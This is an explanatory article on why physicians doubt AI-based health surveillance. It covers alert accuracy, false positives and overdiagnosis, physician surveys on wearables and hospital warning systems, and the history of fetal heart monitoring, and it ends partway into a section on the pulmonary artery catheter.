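# Why physicians doubt AI-based health surveillance, and how their objections have fared when tested

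## What is AI-based health surveillance, and how could it cause unnecessary interventions?

AI-based health surveillance is the use of software to analyse a continuous or repeated stream of data about a person, such as pulse, heart rhythm, laboratory results or nurses' observations. When the software detects or predicts a medical problem, it sends an alert prompting the patient or a clinician to check or act. Doctors usually order an ordinary medical test because a patient has a symptom. Surveillance software runs without such a prompt, often on people who feel well, and repeats its analysis minutes or weeks later.

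AI-based health surveillance is used mainly in hospitals and at home. In hospitals, early warning systems estimate each inpatient's risk of getting worse and update it every few minutes or hours. At home, the data come from watches, adhesive patches and small recorders that doctors implant under the skin. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* puts the number of smartwatches with pulse sensors at about half a billion, one for every sixteen people on Earth. The hope behind home monitoring, as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes it, is that software could monitor patients continuously between their infrequent visits to a family doctor and alert the doctor only when there is something to act on.

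Many physicians distrust AI-based health surveillance for four reasons. They expect it to cause unnecessary interventions, meaning tests, treatments or transfers that do not improve the patient's prospects. They expect extra work, since somebody has to answer every alert, including the false ones. They fear liability if they overrule an alert and the patient later comes to harm. They also consider the evidence of benefit weak. Even a correct alert can lead to an unnecessary intervention, so the first objection needs the most explanation.

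### From sensor to treatment

One example of AI-based health surveillance is the Apple Watch's high blood pressure (hypertension) notification, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared in September 2025. Apple (2025) describes how it works. An optical sensor on the wrist records changes in blood volume for 60 seconds about every two hours, provided the wearer is sitting still. A deep-learning model reduces each recording to a set of features, and simpler models turn those features into a risk score. The software drops scores from sleeping hours, averages the rest over 30 days and compares the average with a fixed threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the wearer gets a notification, which doesn't include a blood pressure reading. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) reports that the notification encourages wearers to measure their blood pressure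 at home for seven days and then consult a doctor, who may reassure them, order more tests or prescribe medication.

AI-based surveillance in hospitals is faster and alerts staff directly. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that hundreds of hospitals run inside their electronic records. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the system messaged the nurse and the physician, who were to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. They did not have to take any particular action.

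Almost any step in this process can lead to an unnecessary intervention. A sensor can pick up noise, which is why Apple discards recordings made during movement. Raising the alert threshold disturbs fewer healthy people but misses more sick ones. Apple set its threshold to keep false alerts rare, so its feature misses most wearers with hypertension. Stanford chose a threshold of 65 because about one in five alerts was correct at that score. Those alerts caught about one in five deteriorations.

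An AI alert can be too vague to use. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American for *AI enters the exam room* about a chest-worn sensor that flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics. She often responded to its alarms and found nothing wrong, and the hospital dropped the device after piloting it for about a year.

Even a correct alert can lead to harmful treatment. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when the hospital's software flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. The hospital's protocol for flagged patients called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge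 nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a physician who overheard them ordered a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Scientific American reported the case from Hart's account, and the hospital would not discuss it. The woman may well have had sepsis, but routine fluids could still have harmed her.

### False positives, overdiagnosis and overtreatment

A false positive is an alert for a condition the person does not have. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* reports a Japanese study in which 3,820 people with high blood pressure used a home heart monitor for three months. The device flagged 1,700 of them at least once for possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that often causes no symptoms but raises the risk of stroke. Physicians who read the recordings confirmed it in 220 of those flagged, or about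 one in eight.

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. Follow-up tests confirm the alert, but the patient gains nothing. *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence* (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025) uses the Danish LOOP trial as an example. The trial's investigators recruited 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with risk factors for stroke and gave a randomly chosen group implanted heart recorders. They found atrial fibrillation in 32% of that group, compared with about 12% of those under usual care, and treated it, but strokes did not fall significantly. It seems that some of the extra cases did not need to be detected.

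Overtreatment is treatment whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit for the person treated. It commonly follows overdiagnosis because doctors cannot tell harmless cases from dangerous ones at diagnosis and so manage them all the same way, as *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains. It can also happen without overdiagnosis, and the fluids for Hart's patient would have been an example.

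False positives, overdiagnosis and overtreatment each require different evidence. A better test can reveal a false positive in an individual patient, often within days, but it can't identify an overdiagnosed patient. Brodersen (2017) argues in *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* that researchers can measure overdiagnosis only in groups, ideally by randomising people to screening or no screening, following both groups for years and comparing the number of diagnoses. If they stop too early, they count some people as overdiagnosed whose disease would have become apparent later without screening. In the European trial of prostate cancer screening, the estimated number of overdiagnosed men per death prevented fell from 47 after nine years to 27 after thirteen. Measuring overtreatment requires a trial of the treatment in the kind of patient the software finds.

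A more accurate device produces fewer false positives, but Green and colleagues point out that it can increase overdiagnosis, because it detects subtler abnormalities in people doctors would not otherwise have tested.

### Why most alerts for a rare condition are wrong

In Apple's validation study, the watch alerted 241 of the 585 participants who had hypertension and gave no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 who did not. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who get an alert, was 41.2%, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition who get no alert, was 92.3%.

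Neither figure tells a person who has just received an alert how likely it is to be right. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the test and also on prevalence, the share of the monitored people who have the condition:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

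The numerator is the correct alerts and the denominator is all alerts. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity monitors 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the condition. Of the 100 who have it, 90 get an alert. Of the 9,900 who do not, 5% get one too, which makes 495. So 90 alerts out of 585 are right, about 15%. The same software does much better or much worse in other populations:

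| Prevalence | True alerts per 10,000 people | False alerts per 10,000 people | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | about 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | about 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | about 67% |

Raising a test's accuracy helps less than one might expect when the condition is rare. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* uses the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. With those numbers, only 9% of positive results are correct.

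Real products show the same effect. The FDA file on the Apple feature compares it with Viz HCM, software that reads hospital heart traces for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Viz HCM has a higher specificity than Apple's feature (99.1% against 92.3%) but a much lower positive predictive value (13.7% against 70.9%). This is because the predictive value for Viz HCM is based on an assumed prevalence of one in 500, whereas 31.4% of the people in Apple's analysis had hypertension.

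Prevalence also varies among the users of a single device. The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* describes an analysis that applied Apple's accuracy figures to a national survey of American adults. An alert would be right 47% of the time for people under 30 and 81% for people aged 60 and over. The analysis assumed the same accuracy at every age, although in Apple's own study the watch had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60.

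### What repeated checking adds

These calculations cover a single assessment, but surveillance repeats the assessment indefinitely. Suppose software checks a healthy person once a day and raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, a better specificity than either product above achieves. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. A hospital score updated every 15 minutes runs 365 times in less than four days, and the median stay on the wards that Gallo and colleagues studied was four days.

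In practice, a person's daily results are not independent, because someone whose pulse shape the model scores highly today will probably have a similar pulse tomorrow. People whose blood pressure is just under the cut-off for hypertension are especially likely to get false alerts. In Apple's validation study, they made up about a quarter of the participants without hypertension but received more than half of the false alerts.

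The FDA file describes Apple's analysis of data from people over six separate 30-day windows. Specificity was 92.3% per window, so if the windows were independent, about 62% of those without hypertension would have had no false alerts. In fact 86.4% had none, and most of those who did get a false alert got it in the first month. The group was small, at 187 people, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. False positives also recur in the same people in HIV testing. In *True and False Positive HIV Point of Care Test Results*, 51 women came back for testing after a false positive and 15 of them had another, although the false-positive rate of the individual kits, where the researchers could estimate it, was 0.3% or lower.

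At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, 10,000 healthy people will get about 3,650 false alarms a year, whether or not one day's result depends on another's. If the results are dependent, the alarms go to fewer people, who get them more often.

Designers can cut the number of messages by requiring several positive results before the software raises an alert, a type of rule that *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* covers. They can also group consecutive high scores into one episode, so that only the first triggers a message unless the risk rises substantially. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes such a scheme and points out that it reduces the burden of alerts without making any single prediction more accurate.

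*Detection of Common Respiratory Infections, Including COVID-19, Using Consumer Wearable Devices* describes a study that used data from health care workers' wearable devices to predict respiratory infection each day. The 27,636 predictions produced 665 alerts, and a positive test confirmed 63 of them. That is fewer than one in ten, but the workers took no test after 153 of the alerts, so the real share of correct alerts may be somewhat higher.

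### Why accuracy cannot settle the dispute

Even if every alert were correct, doctors would still not know whether the alerts helped patients. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that a predictive model estimates who will probably get worse under the care they already receive, not what would happen if clinicians acted on the prediction. They cite research on 21 hospitals in which the patients with the highest predicted risk of readmission were not reliably the ones a follow-up programme helped most. Although the Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 people, Green and colleagues note that it had no comparison group, so it could test the watch's accuracy but not whether wearing it benefited anyone.

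A randomised trial can show how alerts affect patients. Investigators randomly assign patients, or whole wards, to care with or without alerts. This makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in deaths, bleeding or the number of procedures is good evidence of what the alerts did. Trials are expensive and hard to run in a working hospital, and they are less informative if staff carry habits from the wards with alerts to the wards without them.

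A before-and-after study compares patients treated before the software arrived with patients treated afterwards. It is cheap to run and can show that outcomes changed, but it cannot by itself show that the software was the cause, since staffing, treatments and patients change too. Kosmidis and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, a warning system on Canadian medical wards, and found that deaths outside palliative care were 26% lower after its introduction than before. After adjusting for the trend on comparable wards without the alerts, they estimated a 21% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from a halving of deaths to a 24% increase.

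A regression-discontinuity study compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Patients whose scores peak at 64.9 and 65.1 are much alike, but only the patient at 65.1 sets off an alert. If outcomes jump at exactly 65, the alert is the most likely reason. Gallo and colleagues compared 963 patients within seven points of the threshold. They estimated that crossing it cut the combined rate of emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. They found no significant jump among patients whose scores the staff never saw, as expected if the alerts caused the difference.

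The result is still fragile. When the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the confidence interval included zero, and they found no significant effect on deaths. The estimate also applies only to patients with scores near the threshold of 65, so a hospital can't infer much from it about what would happen if it lowered the threshold and alerted staff to many healthier people. Because the score, the message and the bedside meeting were used together, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the prediction and how much from having a nurse and a doctor stop to talk about the patient.

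## What do physicians say they object to?

Most physicians say in surveys that they would like to use AI and wearable devices in their work, but they give reasons for not relying on them yet. They usually cite possible errors, missing evidence, liability and lack of time. They mention unnecessary tests and treatments less often, partly because the largest recent survey had no direct question about them.

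### Wide interest, little routine use

That survey covers consumer wearables, meaning smartwatches, fitness trackers, rings and glucose sensors that patients buy for themselves. It excludes devices that doctors prescribe. The American Medical Association (AMA, 2026), the main professional body for US doctors, ran it with the medical news company Medscape between January and March 2026. They questioned 2,222 physicians in the US, Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain.

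Of the physicians who answered, 82% used a wearable themselves. Between 70% and 82%, depending on the country, saw at least some advantage in wearables for patient care. Only 3% had never looked at a patient's wearable data. But no more than 6% in any country had made the data part of their clinical workflow, a total of 85 physicians across the six countries.

The share of doctors who took some clinical action because of the data at least once a week ranged from 21% in the UK to 37% in Germany. They seem to deal with the data case by case, when a patient brings in a reading.

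The table shows the share of physicians in each country who were very or extremely concerned about three possible problems, and the share who had integrated the data into their workflow.

| Country | Liability | Device accuracy | Lack of outcome evidence | Have integrated the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 44% | 44% | 35% | 4% |
| France | 53% | 39% | 26% | 1% |
| Germany | 32% | 31% | 25% | 5% |
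| Spain | 36% | 35% | 40% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 37% | 32% | 2% |
| United States | 43% | 33% | 29% | 6% |

Liability was the most common of these worries, or tied for most common, everywhere except Spain. This fear overlaps with the fear of overtreatment, because doctors can worry about being sued for acting on an alert as well as for ignoring one. A German cardiologist told AMA that liability becomes the issue when a physician uses such a device to make a diagnosis and starts treatment, and the patient then suffers side effects.

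AMA suggests that fear of liability may help explain why so few French physicians use the available payment schemes for digital monitoring. Across the six countries, though, worry about liability is only loosely related to use. American doctors were more worried about liability than Spanish doctors but were three times as likely to have integrated the data.

### False positives, anxious patients and too much data

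The AMA also asked physicians to rate a list of concerns from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (extremely concerned). The list included false positives and patient anxiety but not overdiagnosis or unnecessary treatment. Among the 2,137 physicians who had not integrated wearable data, patient anxiety had the highest average of the eight concerns with published scores, at 3.3. Liability, device accuracy and the time burden each scored 3.2, data overload 3.1, and false positives 3.0 ("moderately concerned"). The averages are so close that their order matters little, but they are not evidence that false positives worry doctors most.

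Physicians express the objection to unnecessary interventions more clearly in interviews. Helen Salisbury, a family doctor in Oxford, says in the BBC's *Why are doctors wary of wearables?* that people may start seeing their doctor whenever a machine indicates they are ill, rather than when they think they are. She points out that many abnormal readings are passing blips or device faults that need no investigation. *Attitudes of healthcare professionals and researchers* (2025), a review of research on wearable and app data, includes a study of 36 French family doctors who had similar worries about "overmedicalisation", as well as about workload and liability.

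People with a stake in screening who were interviewed for *Key stakeholder views on atrial fibrillation screening* (2026) worried that a false positive from a consumer device could make a patient anxious, lead to a needless referral, and cause bleeding if a doctor prescribed an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Interviews like these can show that doctors hold this objection and why, but not how many share it.

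The complaint about workload is partly about time and partly about responsibility. Shroff, Draper and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Attitudes on the Use of Smartwatch Cardiovascular Data in Patient Care*, surveyed 79 physicians at the University of Florida. The typical respondent agreed that checking smartwatch data was valuable, but also that visits left too little time for it. Respondents disagreed most with the statement that they felt comfortable billing for the work.

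Unlike an ordinary test, continuous monitoring keeps producing data when the clinic is closed. Clinicians interviewed for *Exploring clinicians' perspectives on falls, balance and gait assessments* (2025) asked what would happen if a device detected a serious abnormality and nobody was available to act on it for days.

Doctors' doubts about accuracy do not always match the evidence. The Florida physicians trusted a smartwatch's heart rate readings more than its electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Shroff and colleagues think this distrust of the ECG is probably misplaced. They argue that research supports the ECG's accuracy, whereas the watch's heart rate readings can be off by 10% to 20% when the heart beats fast.

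### Cardiologists are the keenest users

Specialties differ more than countries do. O'Reilly's *Which specialties lead the way on using wearable data for care* breaks down the AMA and Medscape results by specialty. Among cardiologists, 11% had integrated wearable data, compared with 7% of endocrinologists (who treat diabetes and other hormonal disorders) and 2% to 3% of primary care physicians, neurologists and lung specialists. Cardiologists were also more likely than neurologists to use the data in patient care every week (48% compared with 19%). Belief in the value of wearables varied less, from 83% of endocrinologists to 64% of lung specialists.

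The likely reason is relevance, since consumer devices mostly record heart rhythm, activity and sleep, and cardiologists know how to use heart rhythm data. 44% of cardiologists told the AMA that discussing wearable data and its limits with a patient during a routine visit was very or extremely feasible. Only 27% of primary care physicians said the same, and they are often the first doctors a worried patient sees.

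Some of the differences between countries come from the mix of specialties in each sample. Cardiologists made up 27% of the German sample but 7% of the Canadian one. If doctors in a given specialty acted on wearable data equally often in every country, the mix of specialties alone would put weekly use at about 32% in Germany and 29% in Canada. The actual figures were 37% and 26%, so the mix explains roughly three of the eleven percentage points between them.

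The same calculation makes France look more unusual. Cardiologists made up 21% of its sample, so we would expect about 4% of French respondents to have integrated the data. Only 1%, or about three people, had done so.

### Do doctors worry less once they use the data?

The 85 physicians who had integrated wearable data were less concerned than the others about all eight problems. The gap was widest for lack of outcome evidence (2.3 versus 3.0) and lack of relevance to decisions (2.2 versus 2.8), and narrower for false positives (2.7 versus 3.0). The two groups differed even more on what they thought was feasible in a routine visit. On a five-point scale, physicians who had integrated the data rated the feasibility of interpreting it for a decision at 3.7, while the others rated it at 2.5.

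Using the data may make doctors less worried, but doctors who were never very worried may also have been more willing to start. Or neither may cause the other, because a doctor's specialty could affect both. AMA's percentages imply that about 34 of the 85 were cardiologists, although cardiologists made up only 310 of the 2,222 respondents. A survey that questions each doctor once cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to question the same doctors before and after they started using the data, and preferably decide at random who started first.

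Other surveys have the same difficulty. Giebel, Raszke and colleagues (2026), in *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, surveyed 445 doctors with intensive care experience. Those who had knowingly used AI at work were somewhat more positive about it, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether using AI improved doctors' attitudes or whether doctors who already liked it were more likely to use it.

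The few observations that follow people over time differ on whether using a tool leads health professionals to trust it more. In research covered by *Key stakeholder views on atrial fibrillation screening*, health professionals at first checked the results of a handheld ECG by feeling the patient's pulse, and trusted the device more as they got used to it. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports the opposite for software that estimates the age of a fetus from scans. Asked whether they would be comfortable using such algorithms in their practice, clinicians gave an average of 4.3 out of 5 before trying the software and 3.5 afterwards. The study was small and did not involve surveillance, but it shows that hands-on experience can also create doubt.

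### Are the barriers structural?

The AMA's press release for the survey, *Wearable data adoption stalled by system barriers*, concludes that structural barriers such as payment, workflow and regulation, rather than a lack of motivation, limit the use of wearable data. On this view, doctors are already interested and would use the data if health systems made it practical.

Some of the results support this. Interest was high in every country, and in every country except Germany physicians' average concern about clinical problems was higher than their rating of how feasible the data was to use. An American neurologist said the data had to be available before the appointment, because finding and interpreting it took time in an already busy visit. In the four countries with some way of paying doctors for digital monitoring, doctors who used these payments reviewed wearable data more often. That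 last result is weak evidence, since doctors who like such data are more likely to seek payment for using it.

Other results do not fit the structural explanation well. France has payment schemes for digital monitoring but the lowest rate of integration. The United States has the highest rate, even though its billing codes for remote monitoring do not cover consumer wearables. Physicians who had integrated the data and those who had not gave almost the same answer when asked how much payment influenced them (2.4 and 2.3 out of 5). The AMA's full report acknowledges that structural factors alone do not explain which physicians integrate the data.

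The full report also overstates how many physicians were interested. It describes 56% to 81% of them, depending on the country, as "considering" integration. Those percentages can be reproduced only by including the 323 physicians, about one in seven, who said they were not at all likely to integrate in the next twelve months.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as structural. The AMA's chief executive includes evidence standards, payment and workflow among the structural conditions. If a shortage of trials is a structural barrier, the association's conclusion is true almost by definition. But a doctor who disregards the data because nobody has shown that it helps patients is making a clinical judgement, which a better billing code would not change.

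The association recognises this in its own advice. It says that physicians furthest from using wearable data first need randomised trials and outcome data, while those who are nearly ready need help with workflow. That seems a better reading of the numbers than the press release's.

### Objections to AI in hospitals

Hospital doctors are also open to AI in principle. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (Ratnaparkhi et al., 2025) surveyed 941 physicians at US teaching institutions. Of the 795 who could not use AI at work or did not know whether they were allowed to, 82% said they would use it if they could. Those willing to use it most often wanted it for sorting patients by risk, which is what early warning systems do. But 79% of all respondents were concerned about AI making clinical errors, and 81% said proof that it is useful in practice would encourage them to use it.

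In *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, Theilen, Kramer and colleagues (2026) found the same mixture among 510 respondents, most of them European doctors. About 95% were willing to use AI decision support, but 65% were sceptical because they saw too few validation studies, and 77% because earlier digital tools had disappointed them. Respondents in Asia were more likely than others to expect AI to reduce their workload, and Europeans were less likely.

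Four in five of the intensive care respondents also feared that clinicians would gradually come to accept AI recommendations without thinking about them, a concern the wearables survey did not cover. If that happened, false positives would do more harm, because clinicians would not question them.

*Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2025) reports the same concern from interviews with 17 German experts. One, who represented quality managers, complained that hospital software already produced more alerts than anyone could follow up. The only interviewee listed as a physicians' representative, an intensive care physician, wanted prospective studies showing that algorithms do better than standard treatment. The interviews therefore mostly show what nurses, developers, lawyers and others around doctors see as the problems.

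These three studies appeared in 2025 and 2026, but doctors answered their questions in 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, and doctors have had more chances to try it, so their views may have changed.

### Doctors who already receive alerts are harsher

Doctors who are asked about AI in general are free to imagine a good system. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, asked about a real one. At their Pennsylvania hospital, software screened adult patients for signs of sepsis and showed a pop-up when a doctor opened the record of a patient who met the criteria. The software used fixed rules, not machine learning.

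Of the 80 trainee doctors who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful and 50 complained that excessive alerts caused alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many unhelpful ones. When the 67 who were dissatisfied with the alert or its companion treatment tool gave their reasons, 50 said that the software flagged patients who did not have sepsis, and 46 said that it flagged patients who were already receiving treatment. Alerts of the second kind can be correct but useless, because the doctor already knows about the sepsis.

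Fifty-nine of the 67 agreed with a plan to switch the alert off temporarily. Even so, just over half of all respondents thought a well-designed sepsis tool could improve care. The survey dates from March 2022, and only 92 of the 673 trainees answered it. Those most annoyed by the alert may have been the most likely to reply.

These complaints persist with machine learning. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review that includes machine-learning systems, reports that some professionals distrusted electronic warnings because of frequent false positives, low precision and algorithms they could not inspect. Others valued the predictions, particularly when a patient's condition was hard to assess and the alert came with a specific action.

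A specific action can itself be a risk, as the case of Adam Hart's patient showed. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), eight nurses and seven doctors who regularly dealt with deterioration alerts said in interviews that they wanted the tools to support their thinking, and warned against tying care too closely to protocols. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), five clinicians considered a sepsis case and were sceptical of AI advice on the routine first steps, such as initial fluids, but more open to it for harder decisions later. Five people are too few to generalise from, but their preference conflicts with how some hospitals use sepsis alerts, which is to trigger a standard set of first treatments.

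### What doctors say and what they do

Physicians' stated concerns may not match their behaviour. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) interviewed Australian junior doctors but did not observe them or examine system logs, and notes that it may have missed habits the doctors were unaware of. It also suggests that doctors might accept AI alerts automatically if the alerts were usually right, which is the opposite of alert fatigue.

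Physicians' stated intentions are also an unreliable guide to what they do. *Wearables in Wales* (2024) cites an international survey of 539 cardiologists, 83% of whom said they would diagnose atrial fibrillation from an ECG recorded on a wearable. Only 44% of the Welsh cardiologists had ever done so. The two figures measure different things, though, and some Welsh cardiologists may never have had the opportunity.

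The international survey also shows that not all physicians are sceptical. Of the cardiologists who would make the diagnosis, 73% (about six in ten of everyone surveyed) would start an anticoagulant without further tests. *Understanding patient preferences, experiences and engagement with ambulatory heart rhythm monitoring* (2026) describes a separate survey of 500 clinicians, who often ordered a confirmatory ECG when the alert came from an optical pulse sensor. The extra test guards against treating a false positive, but it also creates work and gives some healthy people an ECG they did not need.

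## Which earlier monitoring technologies taught doctors to expect unnecessary interventions?

Hospitals monitored patients continuously for decades before AI, and some monitors led to extra procedures without saving lives. Continuous monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour is the best-documented example. Heart catheters in intensive care and breathing monitors for babies at home also failed to bring the expected benefits. A heart-rate monitor for premature babies had better results, and comparing it with the others suggests when monitoring is likely to help.

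### Electronic fetal monitoring

A baby who runs short of oxygen during labour can die or suffer brain damage, and an abnormal heart rate may be an early sign. Midwives and doctors can listen to the heartbeat at intervals with a trumpet-shaped stethoscope or a handheld ultrasound device. The alternative is cardiotocography, in which sensors on the mother's abdomen continuously record the baby's heart rate and her contractions, and a machine plots both on a graph called a trace.

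Continuous monitoring dates from the 1960s and spread widely in the 1970s, according to *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for a later trial. The largest trial to compare it with listening dates from 1985 and involved almost 13,000 women in Dublin.

*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of the trials that compared continuous monitoring with listening. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with continuous monitoring. The rates are rounded, so they do not match the ratios exactly.

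| Outcome | Rate per 1,000 with listening | Rate per 1,000 with continuous monitoring | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) | Low |
| Birth with forceps or vacuum | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) | Low |
| Seizures in the newborn | 3 | 1 | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) | Moderate |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) | Low |
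| Death during or soon after birth | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) | Low |

Continuous monitoring led to about 23 more caesareans and one or two fewer babies with seizures for every 1,000 women. It is still unclear whether preventing those seizures does children lasting good. Since deaths and cerebral palsy did not clearly fall, most of the extra caesareans were probably unnecessary.

The trials do not rule out a real benefit. The confidence interval for deaths includes a reduction of 41%, and the INFANT protocol cites an analysis in which continuous monitoring cut the odds of death from lack of oxygen during labour by 58%. The interval around that 58% was very wide, from 2% to 83%, and deciding why a baby died involves more judgement than counting deaths. Most of the trials are over thirty years old. The women in the Dublin trial had one-to-one care throughout labour, which may have made listening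 unusually effective.

An abnormal trace is a poor predictor of lasting harm. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of 99.8% for cerebral palsy, meaning that only about two in 1,000 babies whose traces showed patterns doctors consider worrying developed the condition. Experts also disagree about what a trace shows, and the same expert may read it differently on another day.

Continuous monitoring stayed in use anyway. At least 85% of women in labour in the United States have it, according to De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice*. The researchers spent 121 hours observing a labour ward at an American teaching hospital and interviewed six of its staff. They found that fear of lawsuits and fear of losing a baby both played a part. One obstetrician, who had seen a baby die after being monitored at intervals, said she could help a mother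 recover emotionally from an unwanted caesarean, but not from a baby's death.

Continuous monitoring was also convenient, because staff could watch several women's traces from a central station. Some medical students did not know what intermittent monitoring was. When the hospital made intermittent monitoring the default order in its electronic records, more of the suitable women received it. This suggests that some of the continuous monitoring had been done out of habit, although we cannot tell from one hospital how common each reason is elsewhere.

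### Did computer interpretation help?

Software that reads fetal heart traces consistently should help if part of the problem is that people misread them. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea. The researchers expected the software to catch abnormal traces that staff missed, and to reduce unnecessary interventions by helping staff recognise normal traces.

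Researchers recruited women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013 and analysed results for 46,042 of them. All the women had continuous fetal heart rate monitoring, and a randomly chosen half also had software that showed a blue, yellow or red alert depending on how abnormal the trace looked. Staff decided how to respond to the alerts.

The software made no measurable difference to the babies. In the group with it, 172 babies died or had serious problems linked to birth, compared with 171 in the group without it (0.7% in each). The confidence interval ran from an 18% reduction in risk to a 25% increase. Children followed up at age two had developed equally well in both groups.

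The software did not reduce interventions either. Caesarean rates were 24.4% with the software and 23.8% without it, and rates of forceps or vacuum delivery were 24.5% and 24.7%. Staff using the software took blood samples from babies' scalps, a test for lack of oxygen, slightly more often (10.3% of women compared with 9.5%). INFANT is therefore good evidence that this software did not solve the problem, but it does not show that computer alerts cause many extra operations. The extra caesareans in the older trials came from continuous monitoring itself, which both INFANT groups had.

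Many of the alerts were wrong. An expert who checked the last red alert on 473 traces judged 58% of these alerts valid. In another 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

More accurate alerts might not have been enough, though. A panel reviewed the care of 71 babies who had a bad outcome and signs of oxygen shortage in their blood. It judged that poor care had probably affected the outcome for 14 of 35 babies in the software group and 13 of 36 in the other. Most of the preventable failures seemed to happen after staff had recognised the abnormal trace, when they chose the wrong response.

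*Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* questions the result because the same staff cared for both groups. Using the software may have taught them to read traces better without it, which would hide some of its benefit. Brocklehurst and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had expected the software to help most with clinicians who are naturally poor at recognising patterns and would not improve with training.

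### Newer AI for fetal traces

INFANT tested an older kind of software. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* describes this software, and the systems in two other randomised trials, as using features that engineers chose by hand, mostly to reproduce clinical guidelines. Such software applies much the same rules that clinicians already follow, so it may add little. Deep-learning models can learn directly from the signal and might find patterns that clinicians cannot see.

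AI models have so far had limited success in reading fetal traces. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics*, a review, reports that they typically have an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen baby with the problem than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One deep-learning model scored about 0.68 at detecting acidic blood, a sign of oxygen shortage, which was similar to the performance of expert clinicians. The modest scores are partly due to small datasets and noisy signals, according to the review.

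Larger datasets are now available. In a conference abstract, Karmakar, Mendis and colleagues (*Poster Session 1*, 2026) describe a model trained on 36,792 labours at an Australian hospital and tested on labours at two others, one of them in Europe. *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* compares how well software and registered nurses assess traces. After INFANT, researchers cannot assume that software that predicts well or performs as well as staff will lead to healthier babies or fewer caesareans.

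Other researchers are trying to replace the signal. Dartmouth is co-leading a US government project to build a wearable, AI-driven system with several sensors for mother and baby (Dartmouth, 2026). Health Data Management's *ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (2026) reports that a programme at ARPA-H, a US health research agency, will move next year from finding better signals to combining them into one result that clinicians can use. If the trace carries too little information, replacing it is more promising than finding another way to read it.

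### The pulmonary artery catheter

The pulmonary artery catheter is a thin tube that doctors thread through the heart into the artery leading to the lungs to measure pressure and blood flow. It came into use in 1970, and by 1986 it influenced the care of more than 40% of intensive care patients in the United States, according to *Obituary* (Marik, 2013).

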